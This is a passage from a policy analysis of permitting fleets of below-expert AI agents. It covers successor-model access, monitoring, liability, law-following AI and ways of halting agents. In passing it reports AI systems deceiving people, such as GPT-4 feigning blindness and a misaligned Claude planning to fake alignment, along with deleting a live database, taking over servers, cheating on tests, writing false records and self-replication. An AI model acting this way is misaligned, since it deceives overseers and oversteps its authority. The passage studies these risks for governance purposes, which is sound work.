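Triggers also work better when they depend on something that anyone can check. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In early November 2026 the company wrote that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026) argues from METR's investigation, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that it already had. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence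 METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A trigger such as "more than 10 million tokens per task" leaves much less room for disagreement.

### Whether repeated assessment can keep pace

On a pessimistic view, testers are already falling behind. An evaluation typically takes METR at least one or two weeks, and its list of models without a published time horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI's hacking suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and without a cap on tokens the best models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. Kinniment and colleagues say the capabilities they track are getting harder to measure.

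These problems mostly affect tests of the strongest models. An agent with a one-hour horizon falls in the middle of the existing scales, where there are plenty of tasks and timed human attempts. A thousand runs at the full 50 million tokens would cost only about $6,200 at the applicant's prices, and two weeks is short compared with a margin of 3.6 months.

The number of agents may be a bigger obstacle. If an authority had issued 1,000 permits and each agent needed a two-week test every 3.6 months, about 130 tests would be in progress at any time. The authority could reduce the work by testing each popular open-weight model thoroughly once, in the best harness it can find, and then checking only what each applicant adds. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes regular assessments of a whole company as more promising than a single assessment of each model at release, at least for risks from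 misaligned AI. An assessor who visited the applicant every few months could examine all its harnesses, memories and budgets together, including versions customers had not yet received.

Assessments of agents that change themselves while working are much harder to keep current. A copy that writes new tools during a job may exceed its tested level before the assessor can retest it. The applicant could make such an agent testable by deleting the tools after each job, so that every job starts with the version the authority approved. The assessor would then need to test only how far the agent can improve within one job.

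## Checking what a stronger successor would inherit

An agent can improve a good deal without new weights, but replacing its model can improve it more with less work. The applicant downloads a newer open-weight model, changes a line or two in the harness and restarts its 20,000 copies. The new model has every account, payment right and connection that people gave the old one. "Infrastructure overhang" is access that people built for weak agents and that a stronger successor can use immediately.

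### How the overhang builds up

Suppose the applicant's agents begin by reading invoices and drafting emails for people to send. After three months without trouble, most customers let the agents send the emails themselves. By summer the agents can pay suppliers, up to $5,000 a day per copy. Some customers also connect them to the payroll program and the file server, because copying figures by hand is tedious. By the end of the year, hardly anyone checks the agents' work.

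Each of these decisions may have been sensible. It is fairly safe to give a file server login to an agent that struggles to keep a spreadsheet in order. But the customer judged the risk of giving the login to that particular agent, and the server recorded only the login, so it still works when the model changes.

On its first day, a stronger successor would have access to 20,000 mailboxes, the right to spend $100 million a day, and customers who have stopped checking its predecessor's work. If the same agent arrived as a newcomer, it would need most of a year to earn that access, and people would be watching it.

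Revoking the access by hand would be slow. If each copy has five logins, the fleet has 100,000. At five minutes per login, 20 people would need about ten weeks to reset them all, while changing the model might take an afternoon.

### What agents connect through

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to other software, so developers don't have to write a separate connection between each agent and each program. One connector to an accounting program can serve any agent, including one released next year. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which proposes a control system for business agents, points out that some tools connected through MCP change live systems, for example by redirecting a company's network traffic.

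*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes another protocol, Google's A2A, which lets agents from different companies exchange messages over ordinary web connections. A stronger agent could use such a channel without replacing anyone's model. Chan and colleagues suggest that weak agents may be easier for strong ones to trick, so a user might want their agent to deal only with agents no stronger than itself.

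Agents often identify themselves with a token, a digital pass that lets software use an account without the owner's password. The token usually identifies the account and the application but not the model, so the service can't detect when the model changes. Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an agent an ID, which could carry certificates about the agent's abilities and tools. The ID could also link the agent to a legally responsible person or company, as a license plate links a car to its owner.

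To let an agent make payments, a business can give it a card or a bank login. In a protocol that Google published in 2025, the user instead signs a digital mandate stating what the agent may buy. Agents can also use smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that pay automatically when a condition is met. Banks usually can't reverse these smart contract payments.

Most businesses have not yet given agents much of this access. McKinsey's *Reimagining tech infrastructure for (and with) agentic AI* cites a survey in which 62 percent of organizations were experimenting with or piloting agents, but no more than 10 percent were using them on a larger scale in any one business function, such as finance. The survey counts organizations rather than permissions, so it is only a rough measure of the overhang. Still, it suggests that authorities can set rules before most of the access exists.

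### Reach and control

Before an authority allows much infrastructure that mainly extends what an agent can reach, it should want infrastructure in place that mainly helps people identify agents, limit them or undo what they do.

| Infrastructure | Main effect | When a stronger model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Tool connectors | Extend reach | It can operate every connected program |
| Messages between agents | Extend reach | It can direct or mislead weaker agents |
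| Payment accounts | Extend reach | It can spend up to whatever limit the bank enforces |
| Agent IDs and links to a legal owner | Help people identify agents | They still show who is responsible, but reveal the change only if they name the model |
| Separate channels for agent traffic | Do both | Services can shut out agents without shutting out people, if the agents use the channel |
| Monitoring and approval of actions | Limits agents | It may get harmful actions past a monitor that caught the old model's |
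| Ways to reverse actions | Undo harm | They still work, unless it can reach the backups |

These categories overlap because people trust an agent more when they can control it, and so give it more access. A bank that can identify an agent's owner may offer the agent a bigger account. Chan and colleagues also warn that people who know they can reverse an agent's mistakes may supervise it less carefully.

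Certificates are only as reliable as the organization that issues them. TRUSTe often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified sites. An agent certificate based on the applicant's own description of its model could have the same problem.

People can sometimes trace an agent without registration. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting distinctive content where the agent will read it, so that the model's supplier can search its records for that content and find the account behind the agent. This method worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade it, and a version based on meaning rather than exact words kept working despite attempts to remove the planted content. But if the applicant runs an open-weight model on its own servers, no outside supplier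 has records to search.

The order matters because protocols are hard to change once everyone uses them. The internet's main routing protocol lets any network announce a route without proving that the route is real. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube at home and accidentally brought it down worldwide. Chan and colleagues say networks have been slow to adopt a version that checks routes. Requiring agent IDs to name the model would be much easier now than after millions of businesses have adopted IDs that don't.

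### How large one replacement can be

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how much can change between one model and the next. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network the British institute has built. It has stronger security than the earlier network, "The Last Ones", and its builders left no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never compromised Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did in every completed run.

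Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 percent under the same conditions. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

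These are frontier models, which no authority would permit as below-expert agents. The test conditions also limit what the result shows. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions should be less willing to attack. The network had automatic defenses but no staff responding to intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. The models had no internet access. Thesis9 adds that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so the models may differ less than "never" and "always" suggest.

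A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no logins. The test is therefore less informative about breaking in from outside but more informative about successors, because an office agent starts inside its customers' systems and also has working logins.

Tests of separate skills can miss a change this large. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that on short network attack exercises, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94 percent. On exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws, they scored 100 and 85 percent. Small gains like these can matter a lot in a long attack. If an agent's success rate per step rises from 85 to 99 percent, its chance of completing 20 independent steps rises from 4 to 82 percent. Irregular's results are also a reason for caution about Zero Energy, because GPT-6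 Astra was hardly better than Sol at evading detection (52 percent compared with 51) and did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

Small models can also change abruptly between versions. In Palisade's experiment, the newer of two Qwen models of the same size took control of the server more than twice as often as the older one. The applicant could use either model.

A stronger successor may also be better behaved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. If that holds outside the company's own tests, it reduces the risk, but perhaps not enough to offset the greater damage a stronger agent can do. For example, a successor that oversteps half as often but does ten times as much damage each time would cause five times as much harm on average.

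### The case for using weak agents early

Banning weak agents could create a different overhang. If people held off building agents for several years while models kept improving, many easy improvements to harnesses would go unused. Once the ban ended, developers could apply those improvements to much stronger models, and agents' abilities would jump. Using weak agents now spreads the improvement over a longer period.

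Early use also lets people see failures while they are small. Replit's fix after its agent deleted a live database should help contain stronger agents too. Governments may respond more readily to abilities they can see than to forecasts. An agent that works in short steps written in plain language can reach a given level of performance with a weaker model, and it gives people more chances to notice a bad plan.

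The main cost is that successful agents attract investment, which may bring more dangerous AI sooner. Suppose that early use speeds up progress by one day now but slows it by *f* days later, because developers have already made the easy improvements. If each later day is worth *k* times as much for safety work as a day now, early use gains more time than it loses when

*f* × *k* > 1.

If *f* is one half, a day of research later must be worth more than two days now. It might be, since researchers could then study the systems that actually worry them. But nobody has measured either number, and reasonable guesses lead to opposite conclusions.

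One objection is that lessons from weak agents may not carry over to stronger ones. Developers can train an agent by trial and error on whole tasks, which gives it little reason to work in steps that people can follow. By 2026, this kind of training had produced large gains, as had well-built harnesses, which made small models much more capable. But Falcon Internet, a technology company, reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Another objection is that seeing a failure helps only if people act on it. For example, Knight Capital's first trading loss did not prevent a much larger one.

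Permitting weak agents early probably reduces the amount of unused ability, which is the argument for early use. It probably also increases the amount of unused access, which is the concern about infrastructure overhang. Which effect matters more depends largely on what operators do after failures and when they change models, and an authority can collect evidence on both.

| What to examine | Evidence for early use | Evidence for waiting |
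|---|---|---|
| Repairs after failures | Operators fix the surrounding systems, and the fixes also stop stronger models in tests | Operators adjust one agent's instructions, and the failure returns with the next model |
| Model changes | Operators withdraw access and grant it again after testing | Old logins keep working |
| Spread of infrastructure | Ways to limit agents and undo their actions spread as fast as connectors | Connectors spread much faster |
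| Successors' failures | They resemble the old model's failures | They are of new kinds |

An authority can let people use weak agents for real work, and learn from doing so, without letting the next model inherit the same access.

### Tying permissions to a model version

A permission should specify the exact model and harness, the actions it allows, their limits and an expiry date. For an open-weight model, the authority can identify the weights by a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files. Changing any weight changes the fingerprint. The gateway that carries all the agents' outside actions would hold the logins and use them only for copies with the approved fingerprint. A new model would then have no access until someone gave it permission.

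A server configured deceptively or badly could report the old fingerprint while running new weights, so inspectors should sometimes calculate the fingerprint themselves on the working machines. An applicant that rented a closed model couldn't calculate a fingerprint, so it would need a contract in which the developer promised to keep the version fixed and give notice of any change. The notice matters because an updated model may act differently on the same input, as *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) points out.

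The permission also has to cover the details of each action. *KedgeFlow* gives the example of an agent that has approval to take a test machine out of service but uses it on a request that names a live database machine. Checking the agent's identity wouldn't prevent this, since the right agent sent the request. For a large payment, the approval should therefore specify the recipient and the amount, and the gateway should reject any request that doesn't match.

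Logins could expire every day and renew automatically as long as the fingerprint matched. The permission would end with the permit, after 3.6 months for the applicant's one-hour agent. Nobody would then have to reset 100,000 logins by hand. But a fault in the renewal system could stop all 20,000 copies at once, so customers would need another way to make urgent payments.

Developers already use a simple version of this idea. According to Falcon Internet, GPT-6 Astra stays off in business workspaces until an administrator enables it. This prevents the new model from replacing the old one unnoticed, but an administrator who enables it for its better writing may not think about the payment accounts connected to it. Separate permissions for each account would require the administrator to decide whether the new model should have access.

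Banks and email providers could enforce the rule more reliably than the applicant if they checked the model version themselves, but that would require agent IDs that many organizations recognize. The applicant's gateway works without them, so the authority can require it immediately.

### Testing the successor before it inherits

The successor needs a full assessment because its weights are new. If it is above the limit, it should inherit nothing, and the applicant would need Tier 3 approval to use it as an autonomous agent. If it is below the limit, the assessor still has to test it with the access it would receive.

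The assessor can build an isolated copy of a customer's systems, with fake money but the same permissions, and tell both the current model and its successor to reach something they aren't authorized to access, such as another firm's payroll. The difference between their results shows how much more dangerous the same access becomes with the new model. The assessor should run the test with the safeguards off as well as on, since anyone who takes over an open-weight model can remove them.

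The successor also inherits unfinished work. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), models took over from a weaker model that had cheated on tests or written a false record. To pass, the new model had to repair the work and tell the team what had happened. Frontier models' pass rate dropped from 97 percent to 81 percent in these cases. Seven open-weight models passed between 7 and 81 percent of the time, even though Wu and colleagues scored each only on tasks it could do alone. The applicant's assessor should therefore plant a few false entries in the old agent's records, such as an unpaid invoice marked as paid, and check whether the successor reports them.

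Safety rules written into the harness may work with one model and fail with another. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) describes an agent whose notes contained other people's passwords. Four written rules required it, in different ways, to use only the right person's. In one run, an automated process for improving the harness accepted the deletion of three of them, because the remaining rule was enough for the model in use. That model misused passwords in 2.5 percent of runs, but a weaker one, Qwen3-30B, did so in 57.5 percent. Two stronger models stayed at or below 5 percent, so the experiment shows that switching to a cheaper model needs a test too, but not that stronger successors ignore rules. The paper recommends removing one safeguard at a time during testing to show whether the agent's safety depends on a single rule.

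After these tests, the applicant can hand over the work gradually. For the first week, the successor could propose actions while the old model carries them out, and staff could examine the cases where the two disagree. The applicant could then move 200 copies to the new model. These copies would take 100,000 actions a day, so 30 days without a serious error would show, with 95 percent confidence, that such errors happen less than once in a million actions. The applicant should keep the old model and its permissions available in case the successor does worse.

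A month without problems couldn't rule out a rare failure that all the copies share, or misbehavior that begins only when the agent has more access. The applicant should therefore grant the most dangerous permissions last. The successor could start by reading mail and preparing payments, then pay known suppliers under a bank limit, and only later pay new suppliers or delete records.

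## What keeps ordinary people in check, and whether it works on agents

A new bookkeeper also gets access in stages, and many firms eventually trust theirs with the payment account. The case for permission draws on this kind of everyday experience in its fourth premise, that society already lives with billions of general, autonomous non-experts. Aguirre partly agrees, writing that autonomous AI at the level of ordinary people, or even of experts, "could be manageable" because the world's many smart people are more or less manageable. He adds that getting people to behave is even harder than aligning AI.

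He objects that AI would not stay at that level, because developers and users compete and capable systems can help improve themselves. A limit on capability is meant to prevent AI from going beyond that level. If the limit holds, his objection no longer applies, and the comparison with people has to be judged on its own merits.

The harm people do is "more or less manageable" even though it includes more than 400,000 homicides a year. The comparison with people therefore supports, at most, the claim that society would survive the harm agents do, and only if what restrains people also restrains agents or something else can take its place.

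### Why weakness doesn't make people harmless

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are dangerous to one another because they are roughly equal. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Since nobody is safe, everyone has a reason to attack first. Hobbes thought that only a common power strong enough to punish anyone could end this, because agreements don't protect people unless someone can enforce them.

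The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same equality. People are vulnerable to attack, and none is strong enough to dominate the others alone for long, since "even the strongest must sleep". Nearly everyone therefore gains from rules of mutual restraint, and most people keep them voluntarily. Only the minority who cheat have to be punished, and this is possible because those who support the rules are stronger than those who break them. Hart points out that organized punishment has been impossible for centuries between states, because their strength varies enormously.

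Being weaker than a person doesn't make a copy of a below-expert agent safe, because it could still do serious harm through a plot or an alliance. But if people and their institutions remain much stronger than all the agents likely to break the rules together, they can enforce those rules, as they do against human criminals.

Hart also stresses that the facts behind the rules could have been different. Animals with shells hard enough to protect them from one another would have less need of a rule against killing. Agents differ from people in facts of this kind. Aguirre lists several advantages AI would have in competing with people: it doesn't tire or have human needs, runs faster when given more computing power, and communicates at machine speed. Operators can copy it along with everything it has learned, and it can change itself more than a person can. Most of these advantages don't depend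 on expertise, and several weaken something that keeps people in check.

### What restrains people, and what restrains agents

The WorldCom fraud shows how these restraints work in an office, and how they fail. Executives at WorldCom, an American telephone company, had staff record ordinary costs as investments, which made the company look profitable. Betty Vinson, a mid-level accountant, objected and thought about resigning, but she made the false entries. Cynthia Cooper, who ran the internal audit department, kept investigating after the finance chief asked her to delay, and in 2002 her team uncovered $3.8 billion in false entries. Vinson went to prison for five months, and the chief executive was sentenced to 25 years.

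Punishment didn't deter Vinson, who had a great deal to lose, and an agent in her place would have had nothing to lose. Threats may be useless even against an agent that plans ahead. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that companies already have strong reasons to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from theirs. A system that expects this can't be made much worse off, so a further threat adds little. A below-expert agent may never reason that far, but if it doesn't, it may not consider the threat either.

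Reading about punishment has some effect on agents. In Vaid's experiments, agents were less likely to imitate a cheater after reading that an audit had penalized the cheating, though most still did. Models presumably learn this response from human writing. Prison also protects the public by keeping offenders away from it. Agents are easier to shut out, because an operator can cancel an agent's logins in seconds, but this doesn't stop copies of the agent that other people run.

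A bookkeeper who steals from one employer will have trouble finding another. An agent can return under a new name almost immediately, so its reputation doesn't follow it unless it has an ID linked to a legal owner. With such IDs, reputation could be more informative than it is for people, because if one copy sends false invoices, that is evidence about every other copy with the same weights. But a model's good record is only weak evidence about the next model.

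Most people keep most rules without calculating the chance of getting caught. Hart calls this the "internal point of view", in which people accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct and don't just use it to predict punishment. Training can make an agent behave similarly, for example by refusing to help with fraud. Aguirre warns that this good behavior may be superficial, and compares AI to a psychopath who knows what other people consider wrong but acts accordingly only when it suits him. An authority can judge only the behavior, which may change in situations unlike those in training. The operator is also a risk, because anyone with a model's weights can train its refusals away, whereas WorldCom's executives could put pressure on Vinson's conscience but couldn't remove it.

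Hobbes put the fear of death first among the feelings that incline people toward peace, and death eventually ends every dictator's rule. Neither limit applies to an agent, because an operator can restart it from the same files. Hart wrote that rules would be impossible among devils "reckless of the cost to themselves". Agents can be reckless in this way without being malicious. In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents risked spoiling their own scores to run experiments for the group. Permits and logins that expire can stop an agent from keeping its position indefinitely, but its weights last as long as somebody keeps the files.

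It takes about twenty years to raise a person, and the world's population grows by less than 1 percent a year, so a gang or a company that wants more members has to recruit people who already exist. The applicant can double its fleet of agents as soon as it has rented the machines. The authority would therefore have to replace this natural limit with a cap on copies. Childhood also gives parents and teachers years to notice a cruel or dishonest streak, and faults vary from child to child, while every copy of a model starts work with the same faults.

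A person can be in only one place at a time, which makes people easier to find and limits how much they can do in a day. Some institutions depend on that limit, though nobody planned it. Aguirre asks what would happen to the courts if lawsuits became almost free to file. This matters for agents that chase debts. If a tenth of the applicant's 20,000 copies each filed one claim every working day, they would file about 500,000 a year. The county courts of England and Wales receive roughly 1.7 million a year. Courts could raise fees or require a person to sign each claim, but either measure would also burden people with honest claims.

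The last restraint is that people disagree. A conspiracy needs recruits, and any of them may report it. If each of 50 recruits has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting a plot, the chance that nobody does is about 8 percent. If 50 copies of a model have the same 5 percent chance but always decide alike, the chance that none reports it is 95 percent. Real copies fall somewhere between these two cases, but investigators of the Hugging Face attack found no agent that had tried to alert a person.

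Hobbes saw disagreement mainly as a weakness, because a quarreling crowd can lose to "a very few that agree together". He observed that bees and ants live together without a ruler because what is good for each is good for all. Copies of an AI agent working on one task are more like his ants than like a human crowd. People could restore some disagreement by having models from several developers check one another's work.

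### What overseers can do with an agent but not with a person

An assessor can tempt copies of an agent with unguarded money in many different ways and learn roughly when it would steal, which no employer could do with a bookkeeper. The operator can also record everything a copy does, pause it in the middle of a task without harming anyone, and send one correction to every copy. A company that wants to correct 20,000 employees has to retrain each of them, and some may ignore the training.

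These large advantages are the best reason to think agents could be easier to manage than people. A good test record for an agent can be far more detailed than any job reference.

An agent may behave differently in a test than in actual use. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude. The model wrote that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed all its evaluations. A below-expert agent would probably be worse at keeping up such a pretense, but simple deception doesn't require expert-level capability. During early safety testing, GPT-4 asked a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind.

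The other difficulty is that these advantages belong to whoever runs the agent. The methods that let an honest operator test for dishonesty and correct it also let a criminal find the copies' refusals and remove them. With human employees, the state can count on some to resist a dishonest boss, so it depends less on the boss's intentions.

### Making the operator pay

An agent has no money of its own and no fear of prison, so the obvious substitute is to hold its operator liable, which gives the operator a financial reason to test the agent and limit what it can do. Aguirre proposes strict liability, under which companies pay for harm even if they were careful. Liability would be "joint and several", so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence.

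The applicant could avoid strict liability through either of two exemptions. The exemption for below-expert systems requires an approved safety case, while the one for systems that use little computing power requires only credible estimates of how much they use. The threshold for the second would be at most 10²⁶ operations in training and 10¹⁹ operations per second in use. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 27 billion weights trained on 40 trillion tokens took about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The whole fleet uses about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. If the threshold were near its maximum, the applicant could qualify without showing anything about what its agents can do. A model that learned from a larger model's output might not qualify, because Aguirre adds the larger model's training to the total.

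Outside strict liability, a victim usually has to prove fault. If an agent deleted its customer's records, the customer would have to show what the applicant should have done differently, which is hard when nobody can fully explain why the agent did it. Lighter liability makes sense for harms that require an expert, because a below-expert agent is less likely to cause them, but it makes much less sense for accidents and fraud, which depend more on what agents can access and how many are running. An authority could make strict liability a condition of the permit.

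Even strict liability gives a small company too little reason to prevent a very large loss. Suppose a company worth $20 million could spend $2 million a year to remove a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The precaution would prevent $10 million in losses a year on average. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so the precaution would save its owners only $200,000 a year, and they would do better to take the risk. Compulsory insurance for the full amount would fix the incentive, because an insurer would charge at least $10 million a year to cover a company that skipped the precaution.

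The threat of losing money does not always make operators careful enough. Knight Capital's survival was at stake when its trading software failed, yet it had not connected its loss limit to anything that could stop the trades. Liability also fails when nobody can find the operator, as when an anonymous criminal releases a worm.

### Agents that refuse unlawful instructions

A customer of the applicant might tell its agent to chase an invoice that the agent's own records show as paid. An agent that only serves its customer would send the demand. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, call such an agent an "AI henchman", one that is loyal to its user and obeys the law only to keep that user out of trouble. They propose that the law require agents to refuse illegal actions, at least in high-stakes settings such as government.

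The proposal borrows from the rules for human employees and companies. An employee has no duty to obey an unlawful order. A company can get a charter only for lawful purposes, its directors breach their duties if they deliberately make it break the law, and a court can dissolve it if it keeps breaking the law. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that people can go further with agents because people design them. A speed bump slows drivers whether or not they fear a fine, and training an agent to refuse unlawful orders could likewise prevent an offense rather than punish it afterward.

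Many crimes depend on what the offender knew or intended, which is difficult to establish for software. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several solutions, including offenses for agents that leave out the mental element. One of their examples fits the applicant well. In some places, it is a crime to make a false written statement to obtain property if the writer knows it is false or recklessly ignores the possibility. Under a version for agents, an agent could be in breach whenever a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm, so the authority wouldn't need to decide whether the agent "knew" that the invoice was paid.

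The agent would then have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies this as the proposal's central innovation. The idea is still at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) summarize their ideas without claiming a consensus.

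The main objection is that nobody can guarantee that agents will refuse unlawful instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods often fail. Suppose 1 percent of the applicant's 20,000 customers each give one unlawful instruction a month. If the agents refuse 95 percent of the time, they will carry out ten of those 200 instructions, and more if customers reword their requests and try again.

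The proposal mainly concerns agents that match human experts at everything done on a computer, although O'Keefe and colleagues think the law should probably use a less demanding definition. A below-expert agent may not recognize that an instruction is illegal, particularly when the law differs between the customer's country and the supplier's. For an office agent, a short list of prohibitions enforced by ordinary software would probably be more dependable than legal reasoning. For example, the payment software could block every demand for payment of an invoice already marked as paid. Legal training would still help with cases the list doesn't cover.

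### Giving agents legal rights

Salib and Goldstein propose offering AI systems a reason to cooperate instead of threatening them. They would give human-level systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. Their argument is about people's safety and doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

The argument starts with a game between people and an AI system whose goals differ from theirs. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an attack by the AI means trying to stop people from pursuing their goals. The game's payoffs are illustrative numbers for how much each side values each outcome.

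| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If people stay peaceful, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful.

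Salib and Goldstein find that giving AIs a right not to be shut down could produce peace, but a fragile one. In their example, an AI with basic protections gets 1,500 by obeying people who exploit it and 1,000 by attacking them. If attacking were worth 1,600, the AI would attack. People also can't credibly promise to respect the right forever.

Trade makes peace more valuable to both sides. With the numbers in the table, staying peaceful would be better than attacking a peaceful partner if future trade were worth more than 2,000 to each side. Enforceable contracts let the two sides trade in many small steps without having to trust each other. But trade that depends on peace doesn't change what a side should do if it expects an attack, so each side would still need some confidence that the other won't attack.

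The argument is theoretical, its conclusions depend on the payoffs, and it treats all AI systems as one player. A more basic limitation for the applicant's permit is that the argument concerns a different kind of system. Salib and Goldstein consider systems of roughly human ability, within wide margins, that plan strategically and have some chance of escaping control. They exclude "low-power" systems, which people can reliably control whatever the systems' goals. A below-expert agent is low-power in this sense as long as its operator can stop it, but a large fleet of such agents might not be.

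Giving an office agent rights would also weaken some of the controls on it. An agent with its own money could rent machines, and its operator could blame it for losses it couldn't pay for. There is little reason to give the applicant's agents property as long as their operator can own everything they use and answer for all their actions.

### One person, a firm or an army

Aguirre writes that most people experience current AI as a smart but limited temporary worker. The applicant would then be a staffing agency that sends the same worker to 20,000 offices at once. While the copies work separately, they are fairly comparable to individual clerks, except that they share every weakness. Once a single instruction or a common goal directs them all, they are more like a large organization.

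Society does manage large organizations, more or less, but with much heavier rules than it applies to individuals. A bank, unlike a clerk, needs a license, along with capital, auditors and inspectors. Aguirre points out that companies in pursuit of profit also seek political power, become secretive and undermine research that shows the harm they cause. Read this way, human precedent supports a permit with strict conditions for the fleet rather than treating it as 20,000 harmless newcomers.

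An army is closer still in some respects, because soldiers receive similar training and follow one chain of command. Governments have good reason to fear their own armies, but soldiers sometimes refuse orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within days. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that replacing soldiers, police and officials with AI henchmen would remove this protection. An agent that handles invoices poses little danger of that kind, but an authority should be much more cautious about letting one operator's agents do most of a government's office work, even if every copy is below expert level.

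| What restrains people | Does it restrain agents? | Possible replacement | Where the replacement fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Hardly | Operator liability with compulsory insurance, and loss of access for the agent | The operator is hidden or out of reach |
| Reputation | Not while agents can change names | IDs that show the owner and the model version | Services don't check the IDs |
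| Conscience | Partly, through training | Training and testing agents to refuse unlawful instructions | Someone retrains the weights |
| Death and the fear of it | No | Permits and logins that expire | Someone keeps the files and runs them elsewhere |
| Twenty years to raise a person | No | A cap on copies | Copies run in secret or spread by themselves |
| One body in one place | No | Limits on actions, filing fees and human signatures | Agents act outside the systems that apply the limits |
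| Differences between people | Hardly, among copies of one model | Checks by people and by other developers' models | The other models share the same blind spots |
| Rough equality of strength | Yes for one copy, less surely for a fleet | Limits on each fleet's size and access | Agents from many fleets act together |

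## Judging whether people could stop the agents

The third premise in the case for permission is that people can overpower anything weaker than they are. This is true of a single copy of an agent, which a technician can end with one command. But people also have to notice what the agents are doing and find them. Burglars who are weaker than the police still get away if nobody reports the burglary or the police can't find them.

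To stop agents that have gone wrong, people have to notice the problem, find the machines the agents run on, halt the agents, and keep them from returning. All four tasks have to succeed, so if people have an independent 90 percent chance at each, they stop the agents only about 66 percent of the time. Being stronger than the agents helps mainly with halting them. The other tasks depend more on records, cooperation between organizations, and who else has a copy of the files.

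### Three places where agents can run

| Task | On one company's servers | Calling a provider's model | Open weights on scattered machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Staff can check the logs and the bills | The agent looks like any other small web service that uses AI | Often only when victims complain |
| Find | The company knows where its servers are | The provider has an account name, and the host knows the server | Investigators have to trace each machine or cluster |
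| Halt | Staff or the data center can switch the servers off | The provider can close the account | Many owners, network companies and police forces have to act |
| Keep from returning | Staff can cancel the logins and delete the copies | The agent may switch to another provider | Anyone with the files can start again |

The applicant's fleet is the easiest to stop. Its 260 chips fit in about 33 machines, and the data center's operator could cut the power even if the applicant lost control of its software. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes shutting down AI confined to data centers as relatively straightforward technically.

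Noticing that agents are misbehaving may be harder than halting them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that nobody yet has a way to tell, in real operations and in time to intervene, that an AI system has begun to act outside its intended limits. It suggests adapting the methods that security analysts use to track hackers. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) adds that loss of control is fully observable only after it has happened, when it may be too late to prevent irreversible harm.

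An agent that calls a provider's model is easy to copy. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay from March 2026, discusses agents built on OpenClaw, a free harness that became popular early that year. These agents differ from one another only in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all. To copy itself, an agent only has to put those files on another server and start the harness there. The largest model in Palisade's experiment was more than two million times the size of those files.

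Without a model, however, the files do nothing, so the provider can stop every copy that uses its service. The essay says that hosting companies, payment companies and people who find security flaws in the harness might also be able to intervene. It estimated that only the most sophisticated models at the time could run as long-lived agents, which would put a few providers in a strong position to stop them. Better open-weight models weaken that position. The applicant's agent already runs on an open-weight model, so no provider could cut off a stolen copy.

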